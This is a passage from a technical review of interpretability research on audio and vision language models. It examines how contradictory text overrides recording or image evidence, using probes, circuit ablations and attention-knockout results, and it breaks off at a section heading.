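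A probe can still read a signal with such a small share of the variance if the signal is large relative to the noise along the same direction. If a coordinate is 1 for one speaker and −1 for another, with little noise, a linear probe can tell them apart even when other coordinates vary by hundreds. A later layer could do the same if its weights isolated that coordinate. Otherwise, the rescaling before each layer leaves the signal very small. The variance figures don't show which directions carry the speaker's identity, so the share of variance can fall by more than the information does.

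Billa tested whether the model needs the modality-specific directions by removing them from the projector's output and measuring the model's error in predicting its target text. In Qwen2-Audio, removing five directions with 97.6% of the variance lowered the error by 0.1%, while removing five text-like directions with 1.8% of the variance raised it by 1.0%. In Prismatic-D, an image model with a DINOv2 encoder, removing 53 modality-specific directions lowered the error by 11.1%.

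Removing 53 random directions from Prismatic-D also lowered the error, by 5.1%. This does not refute Billa's reading, because a random selection of that size probably includes many of the modality-specific directions. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured how well the model predicts text. A direction that carries the speaker's emotion could be useless for that but essential for answering a question about emotion.

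Billa found that small changes along the modality-specific directions affect the prediction error about as strongly as small changes along text-like directions. An unreadable signal can therefore shift the model's scores, but not consistently towards the right answer. Researchers who replace one recording with another should average the change in the margin over many pairs, because a single large change may be unrelated to what the recording supports.

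### Two image encoders

Prismatic-D and Prismatic-S have the same design and training but different encoders. Prismatic-D's encoder, DINOv2, learned from images alone, while Prismatic-S uses SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, so SigLIP's vectors should resemble text more closely.

The language model raised probe accuracy slightly more for SigLIP's output than for DINOv2's. Accuracy for the number of objects rose from 59.8% at the projector to 64.7% in the last layer with SigLIP, and from 59.4% to 61.4% with DINOv2. For the kind of object, it rose from 80.4% to 81.9% with SigLIP and stayed at 79.2% with DINOv2. For how widely the objects were spread across the picture, the gains were almost identical.

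Billa takes this comparison as evidence that the bottleneck is the language model's scoring rule. But the experiment varied the encoder and kept the language model's training the same, so it can only show that the choice of encoder matters. The type of encoder also doesn't determine how closely the representations resemble text. LLaVA's encoder learned from captions too, yet 71.9% of the variance in LLaVA's projector output is modality-specific.

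Fu and colleagues tested both encoders in models from the same Prismatic family, and performance remained poor even with SigLIP, which was trained on captions. On the dot-matching task, the full model with SigLIP scored 24.6%, about the same as guessing, although comparing SigLIP's vectors directly gave 63.2%.

### Training the model to report emotion

The strongest evidence for Billa's explanation comes from changing the language model while keeping everything before it fixed. Ultravox named the right emotion in 17.3% of 1,002 clips, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six options. It usually answered "neutral", but a probe on its last layer identified the emotion with 55.7% accuracy.

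Billa then fine-tuned the language model on emotion questions with low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to the existing weights. Accuracy on clips kept out of training rose to 61.8%. The encoder and projector did not change, so the fine-tuned model received the same vectors as before. The emotion probe improved only from 55.7% to 63.2%, and the speaker and word probes hardly changed. Billa describes speaker identity as staying at chance, but the speaker probe's 13.7% accuracy is about 12 times chance for 91 actors.

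So most of the improvement came from using information that was already present. The new accuracy is close to the 62.1% that a linear probe could reach on the projector's output. If the encoder or projector had lost the emotion information, training the language model could not have produced this result.

It is less clear why the original model didn't use the information. The model may have been unable to read emotion at all, or angry recordings may have slightly raised the score of "anger", but not enough to overcome a strong preference for "neutral". Accuracy can't separate these possibilities. Generalized mutual information, which Billa doesn't estimate, could separate them because a fixed preference for one answer cancels out of the formula.

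Ultravox would also come close to failing a test on sound alone, since it recognised the emotion in less than 1% of the clips, according to the formula for $k$. This would justify excluding it from a study of suppression, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had lost the information about emotion.

### Neither deleted nor inhibited

Besides being deleted or actively inhibited, a signal may be present in a form that the language model cannot read. Retraining the language model can make such a signal usable, whereas removing the false text does not help.

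El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from counting in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They trained probes on four vision-language models given pictures of one to nine objects. One set of probes predicted the true number, and another predicted the number the model was about to give. Both could succeed on the same model, but they relied on different directions in its internal states, and for nonlinear probes those directions were almost unrelated. Probes could also read the true number in earlier layers than the model's answer. This would explain how a model can encode the right count and still report the wrong one.

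The researchers then pushed the model's states away from the direction for its original answer and towards the direction for the true count. Accuracy rose on all four sets of test pictures, whereas pushing in random directions lowered it. This shows that these directions influence the model's answer. But the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction, so the result would have been the same even if the model had held no information about the number of objects in that picture.

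This kind of mismatch is a poor explanation for conflicts over spoken words, because the words became easier to read inside the language model in both of Billa's speech models. It is more likely to explain conflicts over emotion, since the models that Gao and colleagues tested often misidentified emotion even without the contradictory text.

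## Whether one input can overwrite the other inside the network

Even if the language model receives the evidence in a usable form, the contradictory text might still replace that evidence before the model produces an answer. Whether this can happen at a given position depends first on the order of the inputs.

### What the order of the inputs allows

Before the first layer, the state at position $i$ depends only on the input at that position. Because of the causal mask, no layer can add anything from later positions, so in every layer

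$$h_i^{l} = F_i^{l}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

where $x_j$ is the input vector at position $j$ and $F_i^l$ stands for everything the model computes up to layer $l$.

Suppose the recording fills the first 80 positions and the description starts at position 81. Changing or deleting the description doesn't alter the first 80 states in any layer, or the keys and values each layer calculates from them. Later positions can therefore draw on the same information from the recording with or without the description. The description can only change how much attention those positions give the recording and what happens to that information afterwards.

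This is also the order in which Qwen2-Audio followed the text more often, so the cause of those answers must lie at later positions.

Evidence can still fade from the recording's positions for other reasons, as speaker identity did in Billa's probes of Qwen2-Audio. Attention in layer 20 can only use the states that enter that layer, so it can't use anything that has faded by then. But the fading would be the same without the text, so it can't by itself explain why adding the text changed the answer.

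If the description comes first, the recording's positions can attend to it from the first layer onwards, which can change their states. Text in a system prompt or an earlier turn of the conversation can have the same effect. Some models don't limit attention to earlier positions. PaliGemma, for example, lets image and prompt positions attend to each other in both directions, so text can alter the image's states wherever it appears in the prompt.

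### Text that changes an image's states

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) studied how text placed before an image affects the model's representation of that image. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which, unlike several other models, do not require the image to come first. Most of their images showed a few coloured shapes, aligned with the image patches so that the researchers knew which positions held which object.

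They first trained probes to detect whether an object was the one the question asked about, as in "What shapes are above the green square?" Accuracy started near chance and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the text before the image was empty or only listed objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The model had therefore added information from the question to the object's positions.

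To test whether the model used this mark, Song and colleagues measured how an object's internal states differed between questions about that object and questions about something else, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to another object's states could make Qwen treat that object as relevant to the question, so that it might count two green shapes when there was only one. The interventions changed about 60% of correct answers on the counting task and nearly all on the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length were less effective.

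Text instructions to focus on shape or colour also made the states encode that feature more strongly. To measure this, the researchers derived a direction for each shape and colour from images without text, then calculated how far the states pointed along it.

To test this effect causally, Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's states from a chosen layer onwards and compared the scores for that object's colour and another object's colour. Freezing narrowed the gap between the scores at every starting layer they tried, so the model does use later processing at these positions. It is less clear how much of this is due to the text, since freezing also blocks changes that would have happened without the text. In a second experiment, they added colour and shape directions to the states, which changed the gap much more at the relevant object than at the other one.

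These results don't show that the model lost information. The text set a task and made no false claim about the image, so there was no overruled evidence to track. Song and colleagues say the model suppressed the attributes that the prompt didn't select, but they infer this partly by comparing the shape instruction with the colour instruction. The colour signal may have been weaker under the shape instruction only because the colour instruction strengthened it. Compared with a plain description of the objects, even the shape instruction slightly strengthened the colour signal. Shape also explained the similarities between states better than colour did, even when the question was about colour.

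The network re-encoded the image with a different emphasis. One could test for overwriting by putting "The square is blue" before a picture of a red square and probing the image's positions for red. The sentence would stay the same while the colour in the picture varied.

Text in front of an image does not always have much effect on it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement, then the name or picture of a person, building or artwork, then a question. The statement contradicted what the model had learned in training, not the picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the answer it had learned in 2% of cases if the prompt named the building and in 83% if it showed a picture. (The larger Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap.)

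Paraselli and colleagues then blocked the positions of the name or picture from attending to the false statement. For names, this pushed the model strongly towards the learned answer, but most of the shift disappeared when they restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. The false statement had apparently stopped the feed-forward layers from adding the learned fact. For pictures, blocking attention in the same way changed little.

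A probe might fail to find the learned fact at the name's positions because the model never put it there, which would not be deletion. This explanation cannot apply to a recording if the encoder and projector delivered its evidence, because that evidence is then in the states from the first layer.

### Deleting by adding the negative

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a later component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding the negative of that contribution.

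Suppose a state contains $a\,u$, where $u$ is a direction and $a$ is $+1$ for a continuous alarm and $-1$ for an interrupted one. A component that adds $-k\,a\,u$ leaves

$$a\,u - k\,a\,u = (1-k)\,a\,u$$

The deletion is complete only if $k$ is exactly 1. At $k = 0.9$, a tenth of the signal remains, and a probe can still read it if there is little noise along $u$.

The component must also respond to $a$. If the text adds $-3u$ regardless of what the recording contains, the result is $-2u$ for a continuous alarm and $-4u$ for an interrupted one, which are as far apart as before. To delete the evidence, a component has to detect what the recording contributed and cancel it. If the deletion is to happen only in a conflict, the cancellation must also depend on the contradictory text being present.

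Transformers can overwrite stored information. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a feed-forward layer can remove a unit vector from known coordinates by adding its negative, while a parallel layer stores a new value in the same coordinates. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a trained example in a small model with four layers. They were following up a conjecture from 2021 by Elhage and colleagues, who suspected that some components clear space in the residual stream for later ones. To measure how much of a component's output $b$ is present in a state $h$, Janiak and colleagues used the ratio

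$$\frac{h \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the whole output is there and 0 if none of it is. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the eight heads in that third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output. When the researchers hid this output from the value vectors of the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The deletion was therefore a response to what the first head had written.

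The removal happened on ordinary text with no contradiction, so it seems more like routine cleanup than a way of settling conflicts. It can also mislead researchers who study conflicts by adding up each component's direct contribution to the margin. In the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". But it seemed to favour "bottom" just as much when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text as input, because its output always points partly towards "bottom" and later heads cancel that output. An early component that raises "yes" and a later one that lowers it might be a similar pair and have nothing to do with the alarm.

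Much larger models show signs of similar clearing. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. After a few early layers, most layers in the first half produced output that pointed against the stream, while those in the second half mostly reinforced it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both papers interpret the first phase as erasing features.

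A layer can write against the stream without removing any information. Take the state $(10, a)$, where the 10 is the same for every input. A layer that adds $(-5, 0)$ writes almost directly against this state but leaves $a$ untouched, and the next rescaling step then makes $a$ larger relative to the rest of the state than it was before the layer. Csordás and colleagues also warn that this measure misses new features that a layer adds while it erases others.

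Many words and names consist of several tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify nearby tokens from the model's internal state at each position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly became unable to identify either that token or the ones before it. This did not happen at the name's earlier tokens. They suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name.

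As far as a linear probe can detect, this is overwriting, and it happens at a position that combines several pieces of information. A position that combines a recording with a description might also keep only the conclusion drawn from them, but this is a guess by analogy.

### Heads that suppress a prediction

A network can also cancel a prediction without changing the evidence behind it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained in *Copy Suppression* how an attention head near the end of GPT-2 Small does this. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head responds to that prediction by attending back to the first "love", then lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

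For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything except this mechanism from the head's direct output, the remainder still accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

Copy suppression is close to counteraction, because the head attends more to a word when earlier layers predict it more strongly. If those layers stop predicting the word, the head stops lowering its score. But the head does not change the state at the first "love", so it deletes no information there.

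The head in GPT-2 suppresses words that already appear in the prompt. If audio models contain heads like this, they may weaken the false description's answer rather than the one the recording supports, because the description's answer appears in the prompt as text and the recording's may not. When the question lists both options, the heads could suppress either one.

Later work has found other versions of the mechanism and shown when it develops. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head, so it can't respond to the copying head's output. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed Pythia models through training on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Early on, the models came to prefer the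 repeated name, and the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppressed it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand training steps later, that share had risen to 85%.

Dahiya and Blondin then put that head's fully trained weights into the early model. Across three model sizes, this closed 35 to 68% of the gap between the early and final margins. In these models, inhibition is a separate skill that training adds after copying, and one head can supply a good part of it. The experiments show that one name can inhibit another in text, but they don't show that text inhibits sound.

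### A feature hidden below a threshold

Evidence can also have no visible effect because it falls short of a threshold. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, demonstrated this in a network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs them:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. After normal training, the researchers held the encoder $E$ fixed and trained the network to stop reporting feature B.

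When B appears alone with size $m$, its score before the ReLU is $qm + b_B$, where $q$ is how strongly B raises its own score. If $q$ is 0.6 and training has lowered the bias $b_B$ to −0.7, the score is always negative, because $m$ is at most 1, and the output is always zero. With a bias of −0.1, the output could reach 0.5.

Samanta and colleagues restored only this bias to its earlier value in 100 networks where B and another feature, A, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. The chance that an input containing B gets a higher output than one without it rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where guessing gives 0.5. At a cutoff with about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

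Taking the absolute value of the score instead also increased the output, but the result was worse than guessing (0.159) because the network now reported B when only A was present. In the alarm example, it would be a similar mistake to count any rise in "yes" as recovered evidence without checking recordings that support "no".

Some information about B was already lost before the suppression. A and B point in opposite directions, so the compressed state contains only the difference between them. A at 0.3 alone produces the same compressed state as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no change to the output stage can separate those two inputs.

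The result also depends on the fixed encoder, which guaranteed that the compressed state would keep whatever information it held about B. When the encoder could change as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the bias gave 0.501, and a linear probe's score on the compressed state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe still scored 0.722, but a little noise lowered its score to 0.502. Training only the other 15 outputs weakened B just as much, apparently because B interfered with their reconstruction.

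These are tiny networks with artificial inputs. The suppression also took thousands of training steps, whereas in a conflict the weights are fixed and any effect of the text has to occur within a single run. Restoring the bias worked poorly in a version with an extra trainable layer, reaching only 0.538.

Still, a threshold could have a similar effect inside a language model. Let $a$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the recording, as before, and suppose a unit in a feed-forward network computes $\max(0, a + 2t)$, where $t$ is $-1$ with the false description and 0 without it. Without the description, the unit outputs 1 when $a$ is $+1$ and 0 when $a$ is $-1$. The description only adds a constant inside the maximum, but this makes the output 0 for both values of $a$, so the recording has no influence through this unit. The residual stream still carries $a$ past the unit to later layers.

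### Where loss is still possible

Under the causal mask, the false description can cause loss at some positions and not at others:

| Positions | Recording before description | Description before recording |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The text cannot cause loss | The text could cause loss |
| Description | Evidence may never arrive, or the model may overwrite it | No evidence is there to lose |
| Question and answer position, after both inputs | Evidence may never arrive, or the model may overwrite it | Evidence may never arrive, or the model may overwrite it |

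When the description comes first, the model could lose information at the recording's positions, but there is little evidence for this so far, since the closest study found a change of emphasis rather than a loss. The positions after both inputs are more important to test, because the model has to combine the two sources there and the answer depends on the last of those positions.

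## How conflicting text overrides audio on the way to the answer

Two 2026 studies examine how false text overrides audio in audio models. Cho and colleagues studied text that conflicts with a speaker's words, and Banerjee and colleagues studied text that conflicts with the speaker's voice. Both conclude that the evidence from the recording survives but the text keeps it from determining the answer. However, both rely mainly on experiments that remove the text's influence, and removing it can restore the right answer regardless of how the text had affected the audio evidence.

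### Conflicts over spoken words

Cho and colleagues built on ALME, so their transcripts differed from the recordings in an adjective, a number, a time expression or a negation. They tested Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. ALME has recordings of the original sentences only, so they also synthesised speech for the altered sentences. This let them put the altered version in either the audio or the text, and present either input first. They randomly assigned the two possible answers to the letters "A" and "B", and the model answered with a letter.

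Input order affected Qwen2-Audio more in English than on average. It followed the text in about 70% of English conflicts when the text came last and 43% when it came first, or 57% over both orders. Much of the apparent text dominance in its English answers may therefore be a preference for the later input. In Arabic, it favoured the text in either order. Order made little difference to Ultravox in English, where the corresponding rates were 55% and 60%.

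### Finding a circuit for each input

A circuit is a small set of components that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task almost by itself. A component here is one attention head, or one unit of a feed-forward network, at one position. Cho and colleagues adapted their method from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025). *Same Task, Different Circuits* compared how vision-language models answer the same question about a picture and about a text, such as counting the bananas in a photograph or in a list of words.

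To estimate each component's importance, both groups used attribution patching with integrated gradients. This version averages the gradient over several points between two prompts, so it is less likely to miss an important component:

$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{a_u} M\left(e' + \tfrac{i}{k}(e - e')\right) \right|$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on two prompts with different answers, $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' input vectors, and $M$ is the difference between the two answers' scores. Nikankin and colleagues used five points.

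The highest-scoring components form the circuit. To check it, researchers keep the circuit's outputs from the first prompt and replace all other components' outputs with those from the second. Faithfulness is the share of the original score difference that remains. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit that kept more than 80% of that difference.

Cho and colleagues found one circuit for text and another for audio, using separate prompts to isolate each path. They then divided each circuit by position. Data positions hold the transcript or the recording, query positions hold the question, and the generation position is where the model produces its answer. In Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits shared few components at the data positions and many near the answer.

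The image models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Corrected for chance, the overlap between the picture and text circuits was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position.

Two circuits can do the same job with few components in common. When Nikankin and colleagues exchanged the query parts of the two circuits, which share few components, faithfulness hardly changed. Exchanging the data parts reduced it much more.

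The high overlap near the answer suggests that text and audio eventually act through the same components, where they could plausibly compete. The overlap doesn't show whether the two inputs add up at a shared component or one weakens the other there. Both circuits might also lack a component that matters only when the inputs disagree, since each was built to isolate one path.

### Removing one circuit at a time

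Cho and colleagues replaced the text circuit's outputs at the text positions with averages. They did the same for the audio circuit at the recording's positions, and then for both circuits at once. On 322 English adjective conflicts, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording in these shares:

| | Audio circuit in place | Audio circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text circuit in place | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Text circuit removed | 0.82 | 0.45 |

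The rise from 0.33 to 0.82 is their main evidence that text actively suppresses audio. But 0.82 is roughly what the model scores without a transcript, so removing the text circuit did about as much as leaving the transcript out. Billa measured 77.9% for Qwen2-Audio from ALME's recordings alone, across eight languages, and Banerjee and colleagues measured 90.8% on English sentences they had resynthesised.

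The other figures fit the same reading. Given only a transcript, Qwen2-Audio chose the transcript's answer 77.2% of the time in Billa's tests and the other option about 23% of the time. The 0.13 in the table is somewhat lower than that 23%. The 0.45 with both circuits gone is close to what guessing would give.

As with any deletion of the text, the recovery could therefore occur whether the text had outweighed, counteracted or overwritten the recording's evidence, or kept it from reaching the answer position.

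The fall from 0.33 to 0.13 is better evidence that the audio still contributed, because here the text circuit was in place. Some answers must have depended on the recording during the conflict, so the text can't have erased or blocked the audio every time. But the fall is weak evidence about what happened when the model followed the text.

The exception was negation, where removing the audio circuit raised the share slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45, instead of lowering it. This ablation therefore gives no sign that audio was contributing, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored spoken negations, since the circuit may have missed the relevant components.

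The four figures for adjectives also allow a rough version of the flip test from the worked example. That test compares how much the recording matters with the text present and with the text absent. Shares near 0 or 1 have little room to move, so the comparison is fairer in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

- Without the text circuit, the audio circuit raises the log-odds of following the recording from −0.20 to 1.52, a gain of 1.72.
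- With the text circuit, it raises them from −1.90 to −0.71, a gain of 1.19.

The ratio is about 0.7. In the worked example, a ratio of 1 meant outweighing and 0.1 meant counteraction, so these figures look more like outweighing, perhaps with some weakening of the audio as well. This evidence is only suggestive, because removing a circuit is cruder than changing what the recording says, and the figures are shares of answers rather than margins. With 322 items, the gap between 1.72 and 1.19 is also barely larger than chance could produce.

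Ultravox still favoured text after Cho and colleagues removed both circuits. They infer that other parts of the network reinforce text dominance. Alternatively, the text circuit may have been incomplete, since it included only the top-ranked components and the remaining ones could still have passed on information from the transcript.

### Conflicts over the voice

Banerjee and colleagues gave six models recordings along with text claims about the speaker, such as "The speaker's emotion is angry" for a happy voice. The prompt warned that the description might not match the audio. The questions covered emotion, sarcasm and speaker identity, with the identity questions asking for the speaker's gender. The table compares how often each model followed false claims with its accuracy from the recording alone. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for emotion and 50% for gender.

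| Model | Emotion: followed text | Emotion: recording alone | Gender: followed text | Gender: recording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audex | 98.7% | 60.9% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.7% | 54.1% | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 68.8% | 50.4% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 93.1% | 13.5% | 96.1% | 51.3% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 78.3% | 9.9% | 89.1% | 56.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 83.9% | 15.0% | 70.7% | 45.3% |

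Only the first three models identify emotion and gender from sound well enough for their text-following to be useful evidence about suppression. Phi-4's poor score on emotion is at least partly due to information loss. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested recordings of the same words spoken with different emotions and found that Phi-4's encoder does not preserve the emotion up to the projector. In DeSTA2.5 and two other models, linear probes could still decode the emotion from the projector's output.

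Claim order mattered much less here than for Qwen2-Audio's English transcripts. For emotion and gender, text dominance stayed near its maximum in most models whether the claim came first or last.

The sarcasm results are harder to use. Qwen2-Audio was right about sarcasm in only 16.9% of recordings without a claim. Banerjee and colleagues left sarcasm out of their internal analysis, which covered only Qwen2-Audio, because the sarcasm labels were too hard to determine from sound.

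### What reaches the language model

Banerjee and colleagues tested their gender probe on speakers it had not been trained on, with shuffled labels as a control. The probe scored 1.000 from encoder layer 13 onwards. The encoder receives no text, so a false claim can't change this result. Qwen2-Audio's 98.7% accuracy from recordings alone confirms that the language model could use the audio evidence too.

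The paper extends this to paralinguistic information in general, meaning everything a voice conveys besides the words. But it probed only gender, which is one of the easiest properties to hear.

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. A linear probe applied at the audio positions identified the style with 78 to 80% accuracy in every layer of the language model, compared with 14.3% for guessing. But when the model was asked to describe the tone, it was right 19.68% of the time. It called "Go to hell!" angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles.

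The experiment shows that information about tone can last through the whole language model and still have little effect on the answer. It does not directly test a false claim, because no added text contradicted these recordings. Koduru and colleagues averaged the states over the recording's positions, so their result does not show whether the information also reached the answer position. Qwen2-Audio may fail on emotion partly because it already reads tone poorly before a false claim makes its answers worse.

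### Measuring the influence of each input

Banerjee and colleagues next used attribution patching to estimate how much each input affected Qwen2-Audio's decision. The estimated effect was 3.29 for text and 0.18 for audio, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The top 20% of components reproduced the full model's behaviour.

The ratio confirms that the text had far more influence than the audio, as the answers already suggested. It can't show that the text reduced the audio's influence, because that requires the audio's score for the same recordings without the claim. If that score were also 0.18, the text would only have outweighed the audio, but if it were 3, the text would have counteracted most of the audio's influence.

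The estimate may also be too low, because a gradient can miss the influence the audio would have if attention shifted back to it. The audio's influence peaked at layer 9 and fell to 0.5% in the later layers, but some decline happens in any model of this kind, because the audio positions have little left to affect once later positions have copied the information they use.

### Blocking access to the claim

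The attention knockouts are more informative. In the multiple-choice version, Banerjee and colleagues first stopped the answer position from attending to the claim in all 32 layers, then stopped every position after the claim from doing so. The table shows how often answers matched the recording when the claim was false, and the accuracy when the claim was true.

| Positions blocked from the claim | Emotion, false claim | Emotion, true claim | Gender, false claim | Gender, true claim |
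|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.067 | 1.000 |
| Answer position only | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 1.000 |
| All positions after the claim | 0.533 | 0.367 | 0.717 | 0.800 |

Blocking only the answer position's attention to the claim had almost no effect, so the claim must have reached that position indirectly. Banerjee and colleagues propose that, in the early layers, the words of the question and the answer options attend to the claim and take up its content, which the answer position then picks up by attending to those words.

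Blocking all later positions, which cuts every such route, reduced text-following from 0.983 to 0.150 for emotion and from 0.933 to 0.283 for gender. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract and conclusion that the effect appears in free generation but not in multiple choice.

This second knockout is practically the same as deleting the claim, because no later position can attend to it in any layer. Blocking the claim's own positions as well gave identical figures, as expected. The knockout differs from a real deletion only in that the claim leaves a gap in the position numbering and the prompt still contains a warning about a description the model can no longer access.

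That changes how to interpret the apparent loss of capability. Accuracy on emotion fell from 100% to 36.7% when the claim was true, but a true claim gives away the answer, and the knockout hides it. The model then has to rely on the recording, from which it names the right emotion 54.1% of the time, so most of the fall comes from losing the hint. The knockout probably does some real damage on gender, where the model scored 71.7% and 80.0%, well below its 98.7% from the recording alone.

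For emotion, the knockout raised the average margin by 10.54 nats. As in the worked example, the margin could rise whether the text had outweighed the audio or counteracted it, so even an effect this large doesn't show which happened.

The two knockouts also don't test the case in which the question and options can't attend to the claim but the answer position can. If the model still followed the claim, the direct route would also be enough by itself, and the two routes would be redundant. If it switched to the recording, the relay would be necessary. The published results show that the direct route is not necessary, which is a weaker conclusion.

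### Free generation

Banerjee and colleagues then asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the speaker in its own words, and blocked access to the claim at every step of generation. This time they compared blocks in different layers, with the middle block covering layers 10 to 21.

| Layers blocked | Emotion: named false label | Emotion: named true label | Gender: named false label | Gender: named true label |
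|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Late | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.033 |
| Middle | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.567 |
| All | 0.182 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.700 |

The samples are small, so the 95% interval around 0.375 is wide (0.21 to 0.57), but even its upper end is far below 1.000. Late blocking had no effect on text-following, presumably because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the claim.

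The middle block did not seem to damage the model, because accuracy with true claims rose from 0.767 to 0.900 for emotion and from 0.933 to 1.000 for gender.

The middle block seems to have reduced the claim's weight rather than deleted the claim, which the multiple-choice knockout could not have shown. Banerjee and colleagues also tested items with no recording, where the claim was the only evidence. A model that could not use the claim would have to guess, and would be right about gender half the time. Under the middle block, the model was still right about gender every time, and its accuracy on emotion stayed at 0.567. So the claim could still decide the answer when there was no recording, but when there was one, the model often followed the recording instead.

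It also suggests that the recording's evidence was still available from layer 10 onwards. The claim was not blocked in the first ten layers, and if it had erased that evidence at every position, blocking it later would not have restored the true label. The claim may still have overwritten the evidence at some positions, since later positions could retrieve it again from the recording.

This experiment may not have cut the relay that the multiple-choice test revealed. The caption of the paper's main figure says that the generated tokens were blocked from accessing the claim, while other passages describe cutting off intermediate tokens more broadly. Results on the items without a recording support the narrower reading. Even with all layers blocked, the model got the gender right in 0.900 of these items, which would be very unlikely if no later position had access to the claim. The information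 most likely still reached the answer through the words of the question.

If so, the generated tokens' direct access to the claim matters a great deal in free generation, although the answer position's direct access hardly mattered in multiple choice. One possible reason is that a description takes many steps, and once a model begins to repeat the claim, it can read it from its own words. Another, suggested by Banerjee and colleagues, is that the answer options give a multiple-choice prompt more places to store the claim. Their comparison can't establish the reason, because the two experiments differ in the positions and layers they block as well as in answer format.

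### Where the recording and the claim meet

Audio also seems to reach the answer indirectly, through the prompt's words. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied attention knockout to four other audio models, including Qwen3-Omni, on inputs without contradictions. They blocked one route at a time in windows of five layers. When the models transcribed speech, blocking the generated tokens from attending to the recording generally did the most harm. When the models answered questions about sounds, blocking that direct route usually did less harm than blocking the prompt's words from attending to the recording, or the answer from attending to the prompt's words. The first of these two steps tended to matter in earlier layers and the second in later ones.

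Chen and colleagues found signs consistent with this when they replaced the recording with silence and then restored single internal states. Besides states at the last position, middle-layer states at the words naming the answer options had an effect when restored. This second effect appeared in the Qwen models for questions about animal sounds, and in DeSTA and Voxtral for questions about which language someone was speaking.

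Zhang and colleagues point out that a small knockout effect does not prove that a route carries no information, so these results are better evidence of which routes matter than of which carry nothing.

A model can fail to use information that has reached its internal representations of the prompt's words. When Zhang and colleagues joined two clips of spoken commands end to end, the model MiMo-Audio answered 40.67% of questions about them correctly, down from 94.67% for single clips. Linear probes could still identify the commands from the representations of the prompt's words with up to 84.0% accuracy. The questions also asked about order and position, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but loss of the commands can't explain the poor answers.

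The claim and the evidence from the recording may therefore both reach the question's words before either reaches the answer position. Part of the conflict could then be resolved at those words. Banerjee and colleagues' probes stop at the projector, so they can't show whether information about a voice's gender reaches the question's words when a false claim is present, or whether the claim replaces that information once it arrives. Cho and colleagues' ablations can't show this either, because they act on the inputs' own positions and measure only the final answer. Both groups also tried to strengthen the audio by back-patching, with conflicting results.

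## The reversal at the answer position

Gao and colleagues measured what the answer position holds when the two inputs disagree, in a study that combines a behavioural comparison, patching and a probe. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues measured this.

### One recording, with and without the false text

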